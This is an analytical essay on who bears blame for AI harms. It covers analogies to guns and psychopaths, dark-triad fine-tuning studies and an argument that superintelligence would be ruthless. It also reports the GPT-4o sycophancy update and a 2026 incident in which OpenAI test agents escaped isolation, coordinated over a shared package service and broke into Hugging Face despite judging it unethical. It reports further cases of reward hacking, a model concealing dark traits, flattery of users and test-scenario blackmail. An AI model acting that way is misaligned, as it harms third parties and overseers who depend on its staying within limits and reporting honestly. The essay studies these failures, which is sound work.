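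Harari does exaggerate in other ways. He says that AI can "learn and change by itself", but most current chatbots, unlike Matthias's lift, don't keep learning while people use them. He also says that AI agents have shown they can acquire the will to survive. The best-known evidence is behaviour like Claude Opus 4's blackmail in Anthropic's fictional test, which doesn't establish that the model wanted anything. Harari conceded in the discussion that "at the present moment, we still think better."

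The mercenary comparison is also weak because an AI company trains its system from the beginning, whereas the Anglo-Saxons had their own ambitions before the king hired them, and he had no part in their upbringing. A company that sold a knife that might choose to murder someone would be more to blame than an ordinary knife maker, so Harari's comparison reduces the user's blame but not the developer's.

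### Guns and AI systems compared

The differences between a gun and an AI system depend a good deal on which kind of AI system one has in mind.

| Question | Ordinary gun | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Does it act without someone pulling a trigger? | No, apart from rare malfunctions | A chatbot waits for a message, but an agent can take many steps after one instruction |
| Does its design tell us how it will behave? | Almost entirely | Only in part, and tests before release miss some behaviour |
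| Does the maker keep control after the sale? | No | Yes if the developer runs the model on its own computers, but mostly no if it has published the weights |
| Does it have a single purpose? | Yes, to shoot | Usually not, though some products do |
| Can it refuse? | No | Often, but it may not know what the user intends |

In terms of purpose, the slogan suits a general-purpose AI model better than a gun. People who defend guns have to explain why an object made for shooting is neutral. Ng doesn't face that difficulty with an AI model that people use mostly for homework and spreadsheets.

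AI developers differ most clearly from gun makers in how much control they can keep after the sale. A gun company can't see how its customers use their guns, but a developer that runs its own model can monitor each customer and cut off access. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a notable advantage of keeping a model closed. Investigators can detect misuse far more easily by reviewing hundreds of requests from one account than by judging each request as it arrives, and the risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some criminals. But they add that developers have published too little for anyone to know how well this works. A developer that has released its weights can't monitor every user in this way, so it is closer to the gun company.

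The ability to refuse makes a model less like a gun, but it also creates a risk. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares AI systems built to be virtuous with systems built to be subordinate to people. Its results suggest that highly capable virtuous systems would reliably refuse to serve vicious ends, while subordinate systems would be easier to use for such ends if the "appropriate" human authorities asked. But the paper regards virtuous systems as dangerous in another way, as its title indicates. Giving a system firm principles adds a protection against bad users that a fully obedient system lacks, but the developer then has to worry about whether people can still overrule it.

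### Where the slogan fits

The slogan fits best when someone with a harmful aim asks a general-purpose model for something ordinary, as the fraudster does with his emails. He chose the crime and the victims, and nothing in his request distinguished it from a marketing department's. Even then, the slogan applies only to the model, not to its developer. If the developer can see that one account has requested thousands of urgent messages in the names of different banks, it has a chance to stop him that no gun maker has. Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the strongest case for looking outside the model, still think developers should morally bear some of the costs of misuse because they profit from the good uses.

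"Guns don't kill people" fits less well when the user states the harmful aim openly. If someone tells a system to hack bank accounts and it does, most of the blame belongs to the user, as Carro and Lagnado's participants thought. But the system had the information it needed to refuse. Whether it refuses depends largely on its training, so the developer's choices affect the outcome in a way a gun maker's usually don't.

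The slogan is also a poor fit for products with one harmful purpose, but for a different reason. The customer who uploads a colleague's photograph to the fake-nude app is to blame, but so is the company that built the app for that purpose.

The slogan doesn't fit at all when an ordinary request leads to harm the user never wanted. Neither the woman with the heater nor the user who complained about her husband meant any harm. Agents extend the problem to harmless instructions, such as to make money, because the system chooses how to carry them out. Some agents have already gone well beyond what anyone asked. A user who gives an agent broad powers and doesn't check what it does may be careless and could deserve some blame, but not the kind we attach to someone who aims a gun and fires.

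## Is a dangerous AI system like a human psychopath?

An AI agent with a broad instruction may choose its victims as well as its methods, whereas a gun never chooses its target. People who want a comparison that accounts for this often use the psychopath, who makes his own decisions and doesn't care whom they hurt. One news story called Norman, the image-captioning program, "the world's first psychopath AI", and another headline said that all AIs are psychopaths. The legal scholar Elina Nerantzi (2025) took the title of her paper, *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, from the second headline. In it, she asks what AIs and psychopaths have in common.

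The answer affects whom we blame for the harm. If a system is dangerous by nature, its user seems less guilty than someone who fires a gun. But the comparison can also make us overlook the developer's role, since no one designs a human psychopath.

### Who counts as a psychopath?

Psychologists usually assess adults for psychopathy with Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items. Some concern personality, such as superficial charm, pathological lying, shallow emotions and lack of remorse. Others concern conduct, such as impulsivity, juvenile delinquency and several short marriages. The psychologist scores each item after interviewing the person and studying their life history, so the result doesn't depend only on what the person says.

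The comparison with AI usually involves a narrower type, the "successful" or subclinical psychopath. Such a person scores high on emotional detachment but only slightly above normal on antisocial behaviour, and so can plan ahead and hold down a job. Hare was describing this type when he said that some psychopaths are in the boardroom rather than in prison.

Much of the checklist doesn't apply to a chatbot, which has no childhood and can't marry. AE Studio's *How To Raise A Psychopath*, an essay on a software agency's blog, suggests that four of the 20 items seem to fit today's language models: impulsivity, shallow emotions, poor self-control and superficial charm. But a person who matched only those four would fall far short of a diagnosis.

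Some researchers doubt that psychopathy is a valid diagnosis. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) describes the work of Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who argues that experiments have refuted or failed to support virtually every claim about psychopathy. According to Larsen, people with the diagnosis do as well as anyone else in empathy experiments, and measurements of their heart rate and brain activity don't support the idea that their emotions are shallow. Cooperman wonders whether the tests are too simple to detect someone who mimics empathy.

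Nerantzi cites contrary studies, in which people with more psychopathic traits tend to share other people's feelings less, though they can recognise those feelings perfectly well. When researchers asked some psychopaths why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, the psychopaths replied that it isn't socially acceptable, as if it were a matter of etiquette.

If Larsen is right, the slogan compares AI to psychopaths, who may not be a distinct type of person. The comparison could still express something true about AI, but research on psychopaths would be a poor guide to how an AI system will behave.

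### What the two have in common

Nerantzi identifies two properties that human psychopaths and dangerous AI systems share. The first is a lack of moral emotions, such as guilt, remorse and compassion. Jack Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A customer-service chatbot can similarly detect that a customer is angry and reply soothingly without feeling anything.

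The second is intact instrumental reasoning, the ability to find suitable means to an end. A subclinical psychopath isn't deluded and knows what he is doing. The type of AI agent Nerantzi has in mind also has this ability, since developers design it to choose whatever action best achieves its goal. If the goal is to win at chess, the agent could choose to blackmail its opponent. She compares both the psychopath and the agent to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested person of economics textbooks.

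The first property, lack of remorse, has different causes in psychopaths and AI systems. Psychopaths are conscious and could in principle feel remorse, but on the standard account a disorder prevents it. An AI system lacks remorse because, as far as anyone can show, it doesn't feel anything. Nerantzi doesn't think this difference ruins the comparison. She mentions a study in which psychopaths tolerated more pain than other people and were more indifferent to the pain of others, which would make the causes a little less different.

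The difference does matter for predicting behaviour, though. Nerantzi describes Elliott, a patient of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery. He struggled to choose a date for a doctor's appointment, and he didn't become a cold schemer. Missing emotions alone therefore don't produce a ruthless planner, who also needs goals and the drive to pursue them. An AI system gets these from training and instructions.

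### Can either of them deserve blame?

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over whether psychopaths are responsible for what they do, and Nerantzi compares that debate with the newer one about AI. Both debates are about what makes someone an agent others can fairly blame, and whether criminal law should punish only such agents.

One group denies that psychopaths are morally responsible. They argue that responding to moral reasons takes feeling as well as understanding, so it is unfair to condemn someone who can only repeat moral language. They would extend the insanity defence, which now covers disordered thinking, to severe emotional impairment.

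Their opponents think the ability to reason is enough for blame. On their view, someone who treats your injury as no reason to stop has made a judgement we can blame him for. The law mostly fits this view, since it doesn't excuse psychopaths.

Most writers deny that AI systems are responsible for the harm they cause, including Carissa Véliz, who called algorithms "moral zombies" in 2021. As Nerantzi summarises this position, a system that can't feel doesn't know what it is to be harmed, and can't hold back out of sympathy or to avoid guilt. A minority points out that some countries hold corporations criminally responsible although corporations feel nothing either. The legal scholars Lagioia and Sartor argue that instrumental reasoning could be enough for criminal responsibility, as it is for subclinical psychopaths, but concede that punishing an AI system would achieve nothing.

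Nerantzi is mostly interested in whether people judge AI systems and psychopaths consistently. Anyone who excuses AI systems because they lack moral emotions has a reason to reconsider how courts treat psychopaths. Those who still hold psychopaths responsible need another reason to excuse AI, such as a difference in consciousness or the capacity to suffer.

She doesn't choose between the two positions but traces them to different ideas of responsibility. The first is that responsibility depends on inner states such as feelings. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher who wrote about "psychopathic" robots in 2010, later supplied the term "properties-based" for this idea. The second is that a community decides whom to hold responsible, based on how an agent behaves and what people expect of it. On that view, AI systems could become responsible if enough people came to treat them as responsible.

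Both positions leave open what the developer deserves. When a court excuses a defendant as insane, there is seldom anyone to blame for his insanity. An AI system, however, has usually been trained by a company, and that company may be at fault even if the system is excused.

### The case for expecting a "ruthless sociopath"

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an online essay from early 2026, is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI vastly more capable than people. The author expects such a system to lie, cheat and steal whenever that is to its advantage, and to be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies, unless someone invents a technique to prevent this.

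The author argues that an AI that founded and ran companies for years, or invented new sciences, couldn't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the rare ones that work. They think only two explanations hold up in practice. One is imitation, where developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do and then have it do that. The other is what the essay calls *consequentialism*, which means searching for actions that bring about a desired future, as reinforcement learning and planning algorithms do.

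A search is guided only by what its objective includes. A program that plans the quickest delivery routes ignores the risk to hedgehogs, even though nobody trained it to harm them. Adding kinder objectives may not help much, because the essay argues that a powerful search turns mild aims into extreme ones. If the aim is to make a person happy, the best strategy might be to drug them. Given a rule against lying, the search finds ways to avoid getting caught. The coding agent that ended its tests early to earn full marks is a small example of the same problem. People also search for ways to get what they want, but evolution gave them social instincts, and the author thinks nobody knows how to give an AI the equivalent.

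The essay's author believes that language models get nearly all their abilities from pretraining, which is a form of imitation, and that most of the people they imitate aren't ruthless. The essay therefore doesn't claim that present chatbots are sociopaths. But the author also thinks imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, and so expects one of two outcomes. Either some other kind of AI will become superintelligent and language models never will, or someone will modify language models to rely on consequentialism. The author expects ruthlessness in both cases.

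Several commenters questioned whether there are only two explanations. The author replied that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, many people would be working on it. That is some evidence, but well short of proof.

Other commenters expected a mixture, since developers already apply more and more reinforcement learning to models that began as imitators, and thought the result might pursue goals in a roughly human way. One commenter thought that repeating character training as a system keeps learning was more than 50% likely to keep it kind, but was less sure about superintelligence. The author replied that character training works today because, in human writing, a promise to be honest usually comes before something honest. If everyone who wrote such a promise then lied, the same training would produce a liar. The author expected the connection between promising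 honesty and being honest to weaken as a system learns more from its own discoveries and less from human text.

Another suggestion was to have equally capable AI systems judge whether a system's behaviour is deceptive. The author expects a system under strong training pressure to learn to fool a judge that never changes, while weak pressure would eventually fail to correct it. This reply assumes that nobody can inspect the system's thinking, so it would be weaker if researchers learned to do so reliably.

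The author also discusses a difficulty raised by evolution. Natural selection rewards having descendants, but it produced people who fall in love and enjoy learning things for their own sake. The author argues that evolution had no way to build in a ruthless drive for grandchildren, and that people are too poor at long-term planning to have used one well. The author thinks neither limit applies to AI training. The first might, since Shah, Varma and colleagues showed that training can instil a different goal from the one it rewards. But that wouldn't make the system kind, because it could pursue the wrong goal just as single-mindedly.

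I think the essay is right that indifference needs no special explanation in a system whose power comes from searching. The claim that any superintelligence would be like this is much less certain, because it depends on predictions about systems nobody has built. It also depends on the author's prediction that researchers will keep working until they can use the full power of consequentialism, partly because the market for it would be enormous. The author doesn't object to ruthless systems that play chess or design computer chips, and if developers kept to uses like those, the disaster would not follow. So even on this bleak view, part of the cause is what developers choose to build.

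### Asking a model about its personality

Several teams have tried to measure psychopathy in language models. Many use the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire in which people say how strongly they agree with 27 statements. It covers psychopathy and two related traits, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency towards cynical, calculated manipulation).

The early results conflict. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), all but one of the models scored at or below the human norm for psychopathy. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes another study in which GPT models scored above the human average on Machiavellianism and narcissism. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) found so much variation in several models' answers that it concluded these traits "are not stable in LLMs".

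Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, gave seven models a test designed for language models. For each trait, including psychopathy and Machiavellianism, the test describes about 1,000 everyday situations and offers four responses to each, two of which express the trait. The researchers first told the models that their answers were private and that no one would judge them. Most of the models chose very few psychopathic responses and more Machiavellian ones.

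The researchers then changed the introduction. When it said the model was applying for a job at a psychological treatment centre, all seven models gave fewer psychopathic responses, although some had given almost none before. When the job was a leadership post that involved decisions harmful to employees, most models scored higher for Machiavellianism and narcissism, but their psychopathy scores rose in some cases and fell in others. When the introduction explicitly told the models to present a "ruthless strategic profile", most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points.

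That last result mainly shows that models follow instructions. The first two are more informative, because nobody told the models how to answer. However, Popa and colleagues tried only one wording of each introduction, so the wording rather than the situation could have caused some of the change. They cite earlier research in which rephrasing a question or reordering the answers changed a model's personality scores, and models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

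Other researchers have trained these traits into models. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, first tested 318 people to see how the three traits relate to empathy, moral choices and lying. They then fine-tuned seven models on older personality questionnaires, with every item answered to give the highest score for a trait. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. They made versions of each model for each trait, for all three together, and for the opposite of each, which gave 56 fine-tuned models.

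They tested these models on the Short Dark Triad, which shares no items with the training questionnaires. The table gives average scores on its scale of 1 to 5.

| Trait in the training set | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
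| All three | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

Training a model on any one trait raised all of them, and the models trained on Machiavellianism became more psychopathic than those trained on psychopathy. One possible reason is that OpenAI's usage rules forced the researchers to drop 20 of the 64 psychopathy items for its models. But the pattern looks more like a general shift towards bad character than like the disorder that Hare's checklist measures. Training on insecure code led to a similar shift, known as emergent misalignment.

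The changes also appeared outside questionnaires. The researchers gave the models moral dilemmas in which the harmful option was wrong by ordinary standards. The original models endorsed that option 22% of the time, and the models trained on all three traits endorsed it 44% of the time. The trained models also lied for gain more often, an average of 1.44 times in three opportunities, compared with 1.03 for the original models. These tests are better evidence than agreement with unpleasant statements, although the models were still only choosing between options in imaginary cases.

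*ANCHOR* (2026) reports a more worrying result. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 598 examples of how someone with a dark personality would respond. Under standard conditions, the model scored low on the Short Dark Triad, particularly for psychopathy. When the researchers told it that the results were for internal use and that it could be honest, its scores rose by about one point. They concluded that it had learned to hide its dark traits as a malicious person would. That may be right, but introductory text also changed the scores of the ordinary models that Popa and colleagues tested. The promise of privacy could have prompted dark answers even if the model wasn't hiding anything.

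Fine-tuning changed the scores on these tests, and some of the change carried over to other tasks, so the tests do measure something. But they measure how a model responds to a particular prompt, and nobody has shown that this corresponds to a lasting trait. Some of the questions also presuppose feelings. Lulla and colleagues used a scale with questions about enjoying other people's pain, and the Machiavellian models answered as if they enjoyed it. It seems more likely that they had learned how a person who enjoys it would answer.

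### Nature, upbringing and design

Human psychopathy probably has both genetic and developmental causes, but it has no designer. In an essay, AE Studio treats parents as something like designers and asks how you would deliberately raise a psychopath if the child had no genetic predisposition. Its answer is that you would make the child insecure, criticise it in public, tell it that other children were better and teach it to imitate empathy, a "mask of sanity" that helps it win people's trust. AE Studio claims that we treat language models almost exactly this way, because technologists mock their mistakes online, rank them against each other and reward them for sounding kind.

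Most of this confuses insults, which hurt a child, with low rewards, which only change a model's weights. Nothing suggests that a low reward hurts the model. Online mockery can't affect a model unless the text ends up in its input or training data. There it might do some harm, since Tice and colleagues found that adding stories about misbehaving AI to pretraining made a model choose misaligned actions more often. But they didn't test jokes about a chatbot's mistakes, which are a different kind of text. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that models may lack the kind of consciousness needed to become psychopaths as a person might.

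The "mask of sanity" is a better point of comparison. A score for kind answers can't distinguish a system that cares from one that only sounds caring. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about training in general. Still, raising a child is a poor model of how a system comes to sound caring without being so. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* notes that training a language model differs greatly from how a person learns.

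Those differences also increase the developer's responsibility. Parents can't choose everything a child reads, test a thousand copies of the child, or delay adulthood until the results look good. Lulla and colleagues also trained in the opposite direction, using the same questionnaires with the answers reversed, and lowered the average dark-trait score from 2.73 to 1.89. No parent or psychiatrist can adjust a person in this way. Cooperman likens emergent misalignment to psychopathy because a little bad data "generalized into malevolence", but she admits that she is forcing the analogy. In the experiments she describes, the researchers chose the data and can say what it was.

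### What carries over from people to models

The comparison is most useful as a warning against trusting moral talk. A psychopath can explain that hitting a child is wrong and still not care, and a chatbot's sensible answer to a moral question isn't a reliable guide to what it will do. ChatGPT encouraged some users' delusions even though it gave sensible answers when asked about delusions in the abstract. We usually treat a person's thoughtful moral answer as some evidence of decency, but it is risky to do the same with a system that learned to talk from human writing.

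The comparison also misleads by suggesting that the AI system is selfish. Nerantzi describes both psychopaths and AI agents as calculators of their own interest. That fits psychopaths, but by her own account, an AI agent of this kind pursues goals that someone assigned to it and can't reconsider them. If it manipulates a market to make money, the money goes to its owner, so calling the agent selfish draws attention away from the person who benefits.

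The word "psychopath" also suggests a personality that stays the same from one job to the next, but the models that Popa and colleagues tested changed their answers when the job changed. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* doesn't assume that an AI's character must resemble a human's, and would count rigidly following a set of rules as a character. A system that follows rules this way could do great harm without being charming or manipulative, so someone looking for a psychopath might not notice it.

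Several items on Hare's list, such as a need for stimulation and a tendency to get bored, help explain why some psychopaths take pointless risks. They give us no reason to expect the same from a model, which as far as anyone knows doesn't get bored. When an AI system does something reckless, the cause is more likely to be its training, its instructions or the access someone gave it. Clinicians check what a patient tells them against records of what he has done, and investigators can check what an AI system tells them against its logs, if someone has kept them.

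## What do recent incidents show about where the harm began?

OpenAI kept logs when AI agents it was testing broke into another company's computers in July 2026, and outside investigators later analysed about 1,300 of those logs. The year before, it had published an account of how a ChatGPT update came to flatter users. We know enough about these two incidents to apply the but-for test to each possible cause, asking whether the harm would have happened without it. But most of what we know comes from the company responsible, which matters more for some causes than for others.

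### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

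OpenAI trains its models using several scores, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and decides how much each score counts. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes reduced the influence of its main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one, even if nobody asked for flattery and the individual scores stay the same. For example, a man might tell the chatbot he will quit his job tomorrow to breed alpacas. A candid answer gets 8 out of 10 on the main score and 3 on the thumbs rating, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 9. If the thumbs rating counts for a fifth of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.0 to 5.8. If it counts for two fifths, the flattering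 answer wins by 6.6 to 6.0.

Besides using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update was meant to make better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. The but-for test gives odd results in such cases. If the combined effect was only just enough to cause the problem, removing any one change would have prevented it, so every change counts as a cause. If the effect was much more than enough, removing one would have made no difference, so none of them counts. To find out which was true, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without each change in turn, and it reported no such experiment.

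The decision to release the update is a much clearer cause. OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It released the update because of the good results with users, and later called this "the wrong call". If it had listened to its testers, the public would never have used the update, whatever had gone wrong in training.

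This looks like negligence rather than recklessness, because a vague feeling that something is off isn't a warning of a particular harm. OpenAI's account also helps explain the oversight. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly for detecting direct harm by malicious users, though the company also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. Such tests make sense if the main danger is a person who uses the system as a weapon, but they are less likely to catch a model that gives bad advice to someone who means no harm.

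The users' aims explain very little of the harm, because they were pressing a button to show that they liked an answer. The harm may well not have happened without their combined ratings, but nobody deserves blame for rating a compliment highly.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He had good reason to say so, since OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI also wanted people to like the answers, and they did. The two aims usually agree, and the company trained too hard on the one that was easier to measure. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

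The system prompt's role was also disputed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the withdrawal, and to have found wording in the earlier one that could have encouraged flattery. OpenAI attributes the problem to training. It changed the prompt on the Sunday night, before it had restored the old model, and says that this removed much of the harm. That doesn't show that the earlier prompt caused the flattery, because a new prompt can suppress a habit that came from training.

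### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. The agents ran on isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards its customers get, to find out the most the models could do. A research prototype that the company never intended to release did most of the damage.

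The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but they left messages in a shared service for installing software and used the same service to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on its servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI didn't notice anything suspicious until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

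OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an attack by AI agents that involved "dangerous actions that no human directed". The closest thing to users were the OpenAI staff who set the tasks, and they had asked only for attacks on practice programs. METR found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. "Guns don't kill people" can't explain a case like this, because it blames the person who uses the weapon, and no person directed this attack.

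The agents weren't trying to do damage either. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its report on the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says a main cause was agents looking for solutions online. METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since they had already found a way to produce the hidden text but believed the program would also check whether they had obtained it by the intended method. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

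### What the break-in owed to training

OpenAI reviewed its training of the models involved and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test set-up, got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, the instructions required a particular time on a social media post, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. Such probing became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the main model.

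These are cases of reward hacking, so training was plausibly a cause, though OpenAI says only that rewarding the behaviour "may have contributed".

The messages between agents also seem to come from training. OpenAI teaches its models to work in teams and share information through an official tool. It believes some models generalized from this and began leaving notes for other agents where no such tool was available. In rare cases, training then rewarded them for it. Because teamwork is a useful ability that OpenAI taught deliberately, a search for bad training examples would probably not have found the origin of this behaviour.

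The tasks mattered as well. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR says that some tasks were impossible, which the test's creators hadn't intended. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This effect is hard to separate from that of persistence, because agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and an impossible task gives an agent no reason to finish early.

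### What OpenAI could have stopped

The best evidence about any cause comes from an experiment OpenAI ran after the incident. It measured how often a model breaks into systems outside its task, both with the simple instructions used in research and with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. With the customer version, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is close to a but-for test because the researchers changed the conditions and kept the training the same.

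The result suggests that the break-in would have been far less likely if OpenAI had run its evaluation with the normal instructions. But the company calls these experiments preliminary, and the figures may come from a different model, because OpenAI told METR that the main one was unavailable even to its own researchers. A hundredfold reduction may also not have been enough. Applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would have left about seven, and a single agent started the main message board, although seven agents would have had much less help.

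OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation that were using the software service as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI's repair wiped the message board, and the company resumed the tests on 7 July. A new board appeared the next day.

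OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring already knowing what had happened.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. That combination may have been rare, but agents had been exchanging messages since May, and the staff who handled the alert in June knew about the messages. Unlike the testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off, these staff had seen agents doing something specific that the company had tried to prevent. The leaders who dealt with the crash in July apparently did not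 know about the message board or understand its importance. An organisation can be negligent in this way even if each person acted reasonably on the information they had.

The missed warnings may also have affected the training. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model was in training while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. If the company had closed both in May, the model would have had fewer opportunities to learn that such behaviour is rewarded. Training and the developer's decisions are therefore not separate explanations for the break-in, because one of those decisions helped to determine what the training taught.

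### The influence of other agents

Some agents found the message board, described the activity in their reasoning as clearly unethical, and left. Others tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because the next step looked unauthorised, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it went ahead as if it had received permission.

What an agent did depended on the messages it had read as well as on its training and instructions. METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the board as the attack began and found that over 90% quickly joined. It also concluded that the agents working together reached goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. A developer that tests one agent at a time could miss this group behavior.

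Hugging Face's systems had previously unknown weaknesses, and some of its users had left login details exposed on the internet. Both pass the but-for test too, as an unlocked window does after a burglary. They give Hugging Face good reason to improve its defences, but they do little to justify blaming it.

### How far the evidence goes

The table summarises what each factor seems to have contributed.

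| Factor | Flattering update to GPT-4o | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Data and tasks | Users' ratings, and possibly fresher data | Tasks that no model had solved, some of them impossible |
| Training objective | A new score weakened the one that discouraged flattery | Rewards for cheating and for probing computer systems |
| Developer's decisions | No test for sycophancy, and release despite testers' doubts | Safeguards and monitoring turned off, and warnings not acted on |
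| User's aim | Nobody sought any harm | OpenAI's staff wanted attacks on practice programs only |
| Clearest but-for cause | The decision to release | The missing safeguards |

In both cases the evidence is strongest for the developer's decisions, partly because decisions are easier to study. We can be confident that an update would have reached nobody if OpenAI had not released it, whereas the effect of a reward during training is uncertain until someone trains the model again. Training's effect is harder to prove, but that does not mean it mattered less.

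METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so everything known about that comes from OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate and could remove confidential information from METR's report, though METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. The investigators had six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. An investigator would need a great deal of access to answer either question.

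Two incidents are also too few to show how often users' aims matter. OpenAI had a particular reason to explain these two, since its models had behaved in ways it didn't want. A developer is less likely to publish a long report on a chatbot's training when a fraudster uses the chatbot to write his emails.

### What the databases count

The AI Risk Repository is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's database of risks. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) were able to classify 1,480 of its 1,725 risks by source and intent. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans. The other 21% arise from people and AI systems interacting, or have no clear source (the figures add up to more than 100% because of rounding). They classified 35% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with the intent unclear in the rest.

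The database counts risks described in documents, not harms that have happened, so this result is not good evidence for the view that AI itself is the problem. Each risk counts equally, whether it is an awkward chatbot reply or the end of civilisation, because Slattery and colleagues couldn't record how likely or severe each one is.

The percentages also depend on which documents the researchers include. MIT Sloan reported that the first edition attributed 51% of risks to AI and 34% to humans. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024; updated 2025) attributed 41% to AI and 39% to humans. The dates and some of the totals below come from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

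| Edition | Documents | Risks | Attributed to AI | Attributed to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 51% | 34% |
| April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 41% | 39% |
| December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 | 42% | 38% |

The figure fell from 51% to 41% between August 2024 and April 2025, after the researchers added 22 documents in two updates. The new documents' authors presumably had different interests, so the fall doesn't mean that AI systems became less dangerous.

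The categories also don't separate harm that began with developers, training or users. "Human" covers both a developer who chooses poor training data and a criminal who misuses the product, while "AI" covers anything an AI system does, including what its developer trained it to do. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human risks by requiring training for people, and AI risks by setting technical standards. That may be a sensible starting point, but they acknowledge elsewhere that many "AI risks" call for human action during design and development.

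The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of real events, has applied the same categories to 988 incidents. In July 2026 it listed AI as the main cause of 699 (71%), humans as the cause of 281 (28%), and something else as the cause of eight. It classed 560 incidents as unintentional and 416 as intentional.

These are at least events that someone reported, but the labels are strange. Even if every incident with a human or unclear cause was labelled intentional, that would account for only 289 of the 416 intentional incidents. At least 127 must therefore be labelled both intentional and caused by AI. Some may be frauds in which a criminal used AI to imitate someone's voice or face, since fraud, scams and manipulation account for 193 incidents. It would be odd to list AI as the main cause of those. The classification was automatic and used a scheme designed for risks. *Open Problems in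 AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that definitions of an incident are inconsistent, because some include harm that could have happened but didn't.

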